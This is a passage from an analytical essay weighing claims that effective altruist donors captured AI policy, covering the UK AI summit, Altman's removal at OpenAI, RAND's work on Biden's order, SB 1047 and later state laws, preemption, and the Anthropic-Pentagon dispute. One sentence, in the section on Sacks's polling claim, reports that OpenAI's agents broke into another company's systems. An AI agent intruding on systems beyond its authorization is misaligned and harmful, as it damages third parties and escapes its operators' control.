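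Fortune (2023) compared the influence Bordelon described with ordinary corporate lobbying, noting that Apple had raised its lobbying budget by 44 per cent since 2021 and Intel by 72 per cent. The comparison is useful because critics sometimes write as if nobody else were paying to influence lawmakers. Interviewed in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon said that even critics considered most of these people true believers. He was concerned that so much money made Washington's experts reluctant to say publicly that there was little evidence for the danger.

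Politico had also published a report on London in September, in which Laurie Clarke argued that Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. Bordelon claimed in one sentence that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's work on advanced AI. The charge soon appeared in British commentary. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) borrowed the TESCREAL label from Gebru and Torres and said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, by Gill of the Institute for Government, noted milder complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus.

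Some people from these communities did advise the government. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, joined the advisory board of its AI taskforce. But the results were more modest than one would expect if these communities had captured the government. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. Sunak announced that laboratories would give governments early access to their systems, but details were light, according to *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023). Britain still has no law on frontier models.

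The institute that grew out of the taskforce also studied whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. According to Fortune (2025), Sunak had asked for this work. In February 2025, a Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This was the clearest narrowing of its remit, and it came more than a year after critics accused effective altruists of capturing the institute.

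### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people guessed that the directors were so afraid of AI that they had tried to stop him from building it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

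As VentureBeat noted, all three directors from outside the company had connections with effective altruism. The strength of these connections varied a lot. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and then for a Georgetown University think tank that it funded, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Adam D'Angelo's best-known link was his seat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The fourth vote against Altman came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was not a prominent member of the movement.

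Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm's review. The firm found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required the board to remove him.

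That May, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also accused him of giving the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that Musk had brought that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

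Toner and OpenAI have opposing interests and disagree about whether Altman deserved to be removed, but they agree that the directors no longer trusted him. That agreement makes this explanation more credible than the early one. Effective altruism may still have influenced the board. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and a board of ordinary investors would have been less willing to put the whole company at risk. But OpenAI's charter required the directors to put humanity ahead of investors, so directors who weren't effective altruists could have taken the same risk.

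### RAND and Biden's executive order

Section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results. In December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and some RAND staff had complained at an internal meeting about its ties to effective altruism. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had turned from technical assistance into an "influence operation", and Liberty Nation repeated the remark.

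In a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz of Texas cited Politico's finding that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. He also observed that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate six weeks before Biden signed it.

RAND accepted that it had a role but disputed its extent. A spokesperson first said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda* (2025), RAND later said that Matheny personally had "no role" and that its researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked. This is the only episode of the period in which people funded by effective altruists demonstrably contributed to an official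 text.

Their effect on the order is harder to judge. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House until 2022, so officials there may already have shared their views. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher whose report on protecting AI models from theft came out around the same time, told VentureBeat that the order's rules on that subject matched promises companies had made to the White House months earlier. Most of the order dealt with other matters, including discrimination, fraud and jobs.

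Cruz made two further claims that are poorly supported. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, and it had given OpenAI a grant. He also presented the order as a plan to control speech, although Section 4 deals mainly with reports and tests. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

VentureBeat reported in January 2024 that an anonymous biosecurity researcher had described the funders' presence in Washington as "an epic infiltration". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department whose company took no philanthropic money, rejected the idea that effective altruists had duped officials. He said the Pentagon had been working on AI safety long before the effective altruists arrived.

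Records the government later released fit Beall's account at least as well as the other one. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown think tank that employed Toner. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later supported. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the ties did not prove that anyone dictated Buchanan's views.

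### Paul Christiano's appointment

The order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with a reputation for careful measurement. In December 2023 the leaders of the House science committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST's director about how the new institute would fund research (press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They complained about a lack of transparency and open competition for grants, and RAND was a possible recipient. The same complaint could be made about any favoured bidder, whatever its philosophy.

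In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano joined NIST, because his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not give the number of staff involved. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work that Biden's order required, such as testing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. He also said he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring hypothetical risks.

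The Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April. Its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion* (2024), cited his work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, which most chatbots now depend on, and his role in starting independent tests of frontier models. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* based the label "AI doomer" on his published views. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10 to 20 per cent. But the headline was wrong to say he would run the institute, whose director was Elizabeth Kelly.

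The mass resignations don't seem to have happened. Christiano was still a senior technical adviser to NIST in September 2026, well into Trump's second term, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He promised to take no part in NIST's work on OpenAI or its evaluations of models. The board seat is a much clearer conflict of interest than the one his critics alleged in 2024, and it doesn't depend on any connection to effective altruism.

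## How has the accusation been used against AI bills?

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington nonprofit, published a complete draft of a federal bill to license advanced AI. The draft gave critics legislative text they could quote as evidence of what effective altruists would do with power. Before that, they had mostly quoted Yudkowsky's article in TIME.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

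In its *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy drafted a Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act and invited congressional offices to use all or part of it. A new federal agency would have administered the act. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the agency would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Systems at the lowest level faced no restrictions, those at the next level needed a monthly check for new abilities, and developers needed a permit for anything above that. The agency would have decided on permits by an overall judgement instead of a fixed list of requirements. Mowshowitz thought much of this needed to be specified better.

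Neil Chilson, writing in Reason, presented the draft as evidence of what effective altruism's "doomsayers" want. He wrote that the agency's head could halt the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. If the president declared an AI emergency, the agency could also seize or destroy hardware and post guards to keep people out of buildings. Buying or selling even one listed chip without the right form would be a crime. One clause made the agency's rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen.

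The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied that this was "deeply misleading". In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, he pointed out that the bill explicitly exempted weather forecasting, which Chilson had said it covered, and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. His answer on open-source software was weaker. Chilson had complained that open projects would have to identify and track all their users, and Green-Lowe answered that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. He didn't dispute the chip registry, the seizures or the guards.

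Chilson was therefore largely right about how much power the bill would have given the government. It is less clear that the bill represented the movement. The Center for AI Policy did come out of these circles, since it started with money from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, a scheme that Jaan Tallinn financed. But no member of Congress had sponsored the bill when Chilson wrote, and in 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the group could not get funding from "traditional donors" and would have to close within 30 days without it. It closed soon afterwards. The donors may have had reasons unrelated to the bill, since the group later admitted to hiring mistakes. Still, if licensing and emergency powers had been the movement's real programme, its funders would probably have kept funding the only organisation with a finished draft.

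### What SB 1047 would have required

Unlike the model bill, California's Senate Bill 1047 came close to becoming law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and legislators amended it heavily before the final votes in August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the text that went to Governor Gavin Newsom.

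SB 1047 covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model that then existed. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, a covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

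The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system with little human oversight doing something that would be a serious crime for a person. The definition covered other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

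Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly outside audit. It would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

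The attorney general could sue over any violation, but the largest fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger. Those fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation, so the maximum was at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Developers had to take "reasonable care". A developer that had taken sensible precautions would probably not have been liable just because somebody misused its model, though a court would have had to decide what counted as sensible.

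### The three sponsoring groups

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that helps write it and campaigns for it. The accusation fitted only one of SB 1047's three sponsors well.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* reported that the parent group had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

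Encode Justice was a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. It began with AI ethics concerns, but later took money from the part of the AI safety movement associated with Tallinn.

Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. It was interested in the bill partly because of CalCompute, which would have given researchers and small companies an alternative to renting computers from large technology firms.

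### The attacks on its backers

Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, made the accusation in a brief reply to a post listing supporters of California's SB-1047 who had ties to effective altruism. He wrote, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made the most detailed version of the accusation. He argued that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that its director, Dan Hendrycks, was the intellectual force behind it. While working on the bill, Hendrycks had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services to the companies it covered. After the news site Pirate Wires reported this, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. The conflict of interest was real, and it was equally serious whether or not he had any connection to effective altruism.

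Ball also tried to explain why Wiener trusted these people. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball took this as a sign of the movement's "longstanding influence" over him. But Wiener was a well-known advocate of building more homes, so the simpler explanation is that he and Open Philanthropy supported the same groups because they agreed about housing. The grants are therefore very weak evidence about where he got his views on AI.

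Ball's broadest claim was that "almost all other relevant parties" outside the effective altruist community opposed the bill. He was right that the opposition was wide. It included Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. But the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did Elon Musk at the last minute. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to effective altruism, did not support the bill at first. In June Dario Amodei said that such regulation was too early. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the company gave "measured support" after legislators had adopted some of its amendments.

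Chilson wrote in Reason that the bill's new Frontier Model Division would probably be staffed by "E.A.-influenced AI doomers" and could block any research proposal it disliked. The version before the Assembly committee in June gave the division no such power. The division would have reviewed companies' certifications, advised the attorney general and accredited auditors. The committee insisted that this was not a licensing regime, but that was somewhat overstated, because its own amendments would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. By August legislators had removed both the certificate requirement and the division. A nine-member board remained, with one seat for an expert in AI safety and others for the industry, the open-source community and academics.

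From the New World, a newsletter whose author had also attacked the bill in Reason, defined AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". He accused the bill's supporters of changing their story and presenting the bill as an Anthropic-backed measure against bioterrorism when its real purpose was to slow AI research. But the June text already listed biological weapons among the harms it covered, two months before Anthropic gave its support. Some supporters may well have hoped for a slowdown, but the text set no limit on a model's size or capability.

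Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that two of the bill's loudest critics, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, owned stakes in OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated. If a grant from Open Philanthropy is a reason to discount what the Center for AI Safety says, Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI is presumably a reason to discount Tan's claims too. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of a misleading campaign but named Ball among the critics who argued in good faith.

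### Objections to the text itself

In its formal letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) called his wish to protect Californians laudable and did not question his motives. The firm argued that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. Meta likewise wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", in a letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). People can make or answer such objections without knowing who sponsored the bill.

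Legislators could also act on objections to the bill's text. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "catch-22" in an early version. A developer could win an exemption by showing that its model was harmless, but had to do so before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and deleted the exemption. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build an off switch into software that other people had already downloaded, so the committee limited the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control. Later amendments removed the threat of prosecution for perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". Amending the text could not have resolved Tan's objection, which was to the bill's sponsors.

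Legislators never fully answered the objection about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and change. Midha (2024), writing for Andreessen Horowitz in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The bill's final text gives this some support. If someone removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

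The Assembly committee had noticed the size of this gap. It cited leaked figures, which it treated with caution, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That is about 65 million times the 200,000 or so tokens at which, OpenAI suggested in its guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much possible retraining. A cautious lawyer might have concluded that a developer could take reasonable care only by not publishing the model.

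Yoshua Bengio accepted part of this. He argued that open models carry real risks of irreversible harm, and that forbidding illegal use in the licence does not prevent it. If a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, its developer probably shouldn't publish it. The disagreement was therefore about whether models above the threshold would be that dangerous. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, thought the science was too undeveloped to tell and wanted laws against demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Academic researchers from across California called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement that CalChamber (2024) publicised.

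Others objected to particular features. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supported the aim of making developers accountable but said the drafters had forgotten the public bodies and groups of researchers who also train large models. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. None of these objections depends on claims about effective altruism, and some came from people who wanted AI regulated in other ways.

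### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security.
2. It ignored how people used a model. A large system would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.
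3. It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Newsom's veto message never mentions effective altruism, longtermism, the sponsors or their donors. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he contrasted the bill with others he had just signed on "specific, known risks", which resembles many AI ethics researchers' preference for dealing with present harms first.

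A veto message gives the reasons a governor is willing to defend in public, so the attacks on the bill's sponsors could still have affected Newsom. His stated reasons are also hard to reconcile. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the remedy would be a broader law, which the technology industry would have liked even less. Senator Wiener's office made a similar complaint. The nonprofit Accountable Tech, quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Intense lobbying by Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investors seems more likely to have influenced him than anybody's views on longtermism. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had been among the most forceful opponents. That December, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) described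 his campaign as a "winning crusade".

### What survived in later laws

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to do the analysis he had asked for. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047. Wiener used the group's work to write Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks.

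SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group that took the place of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded support from labour, civil society, AI safety groups and Anthropic. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and, for some categories of incident, required reporting only if the incident had caused harm.

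In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the final law still has stronger oversight and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

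| SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final form) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Published safety protocol | Kept | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
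| Whistleblower protection | Kept, but not for contractors | None |
| Public computing cluster | Kept | None |
| Yearly outside audit | Dropped | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Dropped | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Dropped | None |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Dropped | None |
| Fines of up to 10 or 30 per cent of training cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

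The provisions that would have let the state stop a release or inspect a company's compliance were dropped, and the remaining ones mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

The response to SB 53 helps show how much the accusation mattered to those who made it. The bill had the same author as SB 1047 and two of the same sponsors, and AI safety groups still supported it. If the main objection to SB 1047 had been its origin, SB 53 should have drawn much the same attack. Instead, Ball wrote in August 2025 that SB 53's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. His opinion changed with the text, which suggests that the text had been his main concern.

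The accusation persisted, but its focus shifted from charity to commercial motives. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy". In New York, the industry-funded political committee that opposed Bores's run for Congress complained mainly about a patchwork of state laws.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's Senate Bill 813 in 2025 with the support of a nonprofit called Fathom. Under the bill, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers that met their safety standards. A certified developer would have gained a defence in court if someone sued over harm from its model. Critics objected to this protection, but Ball had promoted a similar system of private oversight. The bill did not become law that year.

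By 2026, OpenAI, a leading opponent of SB 1047, was proposing to build on the bill's successors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reported that the company had published a plan in June for a federal law that would copy recent and pending state measures, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, and then prevent states from making their own.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

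OpenAI had been less friendly to SB 53's supporters while California was debating the bill. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode (formerly Encode Justice), the Future of Life Institute and a small watchdog called the Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk, who was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit company.

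Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. He wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode because it had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode.

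This was again an argument about hidden backers, but the suspected backer was a rival billionaire rather than effective altruism. OpenAI had some grounds to ask about money, since one of Encode's donors, the Future of Life Institute, had taken money from Musk. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI demanded messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that this "doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that has to hire lawyers to answer such demands has less time and money to spend on legislation.

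### The fight over federal preemption

Instead of fighting bills in fifty states, opponents could have Congress override them all, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this provision argued that companies could not comply with dozens of conflicting rules and that China would benefit from the confusion.

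The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. AI safety groups had campaigned against the ban, but so had 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. A margin that wide would be very hard to explain by the influence of effective altruism.

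Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to examine whether state AI laws conflicted with national policy. A leaked draft of the order had dismissed SB 53 as burdensome and based on speculation about catastrophe. That is an objection to the evidence for the law, and if the speculation were baseless, it would be a good objection regardless of who had speculated.

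In 2026 the two sides began to bargain. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) that combines federal rules for frontier AI with preemption of state laws. According to the Cato Institute, most of its main provisions, including preemption, would expire after three years. In July Trahan's office published a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in SB 1047. The bill also revives the idea of outside audits, which California had dropped, and its critics have repeated the complaint about effective altruists.

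## Why did the Trump administration make effective altruism a target?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed effective altruist donors for Americans' distrust of AI. Earlier critics had mostly alleged effective altruist influence on particular bills or the people who drafted them, but Sacks extended the accusation to public opinion as a whole. Ten months later the Pentagon was publishing slogans against effective altruism, and a memo attacking the movement was circulating in the White House.

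### Sacks and the billion dollars

Sacks made his claim in a post on X, which Roytburg (2025) examined in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the low American figure to "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that he said effective altruist billionaires were paying to spread fear of AI.

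The figure of more than $1 billion in this claim came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor. Roytburg identified the figure's source and collected replies to it, but did not audit it.

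The figure is plausible as a rough total. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has reported $519 million in AI safety commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone. But Weiss-Blatt was counting money for studying existential risk as well as reducing it, and much of that pays for technical research that the public never sees. To support his claim about propaganda, Sacks would need a figure for how much the donors had spent on persuading people, and Roytburg's report does not contain one.

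The comparison with China is weak evidence too. The two countries have such different governments, newspapers and job markets that their people could disagree about AI for many reasons. Better evidence would show whether American opinion of AI worsened as the grants grew, or whether people are just as wary in countries where these donors spend little.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, the public would probably share the fears those donors paid to spread. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because most respondents to Politico's recent poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity's survival. But before that poll, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, which could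 have frightened people without help from donors.

Weiss-Blatt also called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots. That fairly describes its funding, much of which comes from one couple, but it doesn't show whether the donors are wrong about AI. Adelstein pointed out that AI developers themselves put the chance of AI causing extinction at a few per cent, and that a risk isn't less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

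### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, brought effective altruism into a contract dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company had supplied its Claude models to classified government networks since June 2024, for work such as intelligence analysis and planning operations. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War.

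The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, and months of negotiation failed to settle them. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives its reasons:

- It would not allow Claude to control fully autonomous weapons, because today's models are too unreliable and would endanger both soldiers and civilians.
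- It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans inside the United States, because this violates fundamental rights.

On 26 February Dario Amodei said he could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's demands, although he wanted to keep working with the military. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In his post, quoted by Breaking Defense, he called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and didn't mention effective altruism.

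Pete Hegseth's post about Anthropic criticized effective altruism by name. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces the post in full on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and called its terms of service "defective altruism". He declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with it. According to The Washington Times (2026), the government was believed to have used this designation only against foreign companies until then.

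Hegseth did not explain what the two exceptions had to do with effective altruism, and the connection is hard to find. An engineer with no interest in moral philosophy could think Claude too unreliable to fire weapons. One forum member, commenting on Peacock's post, pointed out that Anthropic had not objected to autonomous weapons in principle. Another, who lives outside the United States, noted that the surveillance exception protected only Americans. People who count everyone's interests equally would have no obvious reason to exclude foreigners.

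Hegseth may have meant only that people with ties to the movement run Anthropic and were willing to lose a contract over a principle. The phrase also fit his wider campaign against ideologies he dislikes. *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, by Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin, describes a 2025 speech in which he told generals that there would be no more diversity offices or "climate change worship".

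His argument about who commands the armed forces was stronger. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that the president and the people should make those decisions, "not unelected tech executives". An army can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may forbid a lawful use of it. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, also answer to voters for how they use weapons.

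But a supplier that refuses certain terms has no veto over a customer who can buy elsewhere. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Hegseth could have let Anthropic's contract lapse, and few people would have disputed his right to. The designation went much further because it was also meant to cut the company off from other businesses.

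Anthropic replied that the law gave him no such power over contractors' other work. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes:

| Statute | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. §3252 | Federal district court in California | Suspended the designation on 26 March and struck it down permanently on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. §4713 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September |

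The California judge also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors. As Harris and Cho report, the judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fifth, which guarantees due process. The Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the designation, which the judge thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The appeals court, however, declined to stay the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the 8 April order, in which the court traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal. After the final ruling, the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its own systems.

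The dispute probably cost Anthropic little money. Its annualized revenue was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion by May, so even the full $200 million was a small part of its business. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Hegseth's post.

### The campaign of September 2026

The administration began to target effective altruism regularly only after people inside AI companies started calling publicly for a slowdown. For six months after Hegseth made his remarks, they had looked like an insult limited to one contract dispute.

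Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on about 9 September and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity before 2030. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned soon afterwards with a similar warning. Chughtai's former colleague Josh Engels announced that he had left three weeks earlier for the testing group METR.

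On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expected great benefits from AI, but argued that companies should slow down so that their ability to control it could keep up. He wrote that competitive pressure did not justify letting AI's abilities outrun the work of aligning and monitoring it. He proposed outside monitors for AI companies and, eventually, international coordination that would include China. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed. These men run competing companies, and effective altruism would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

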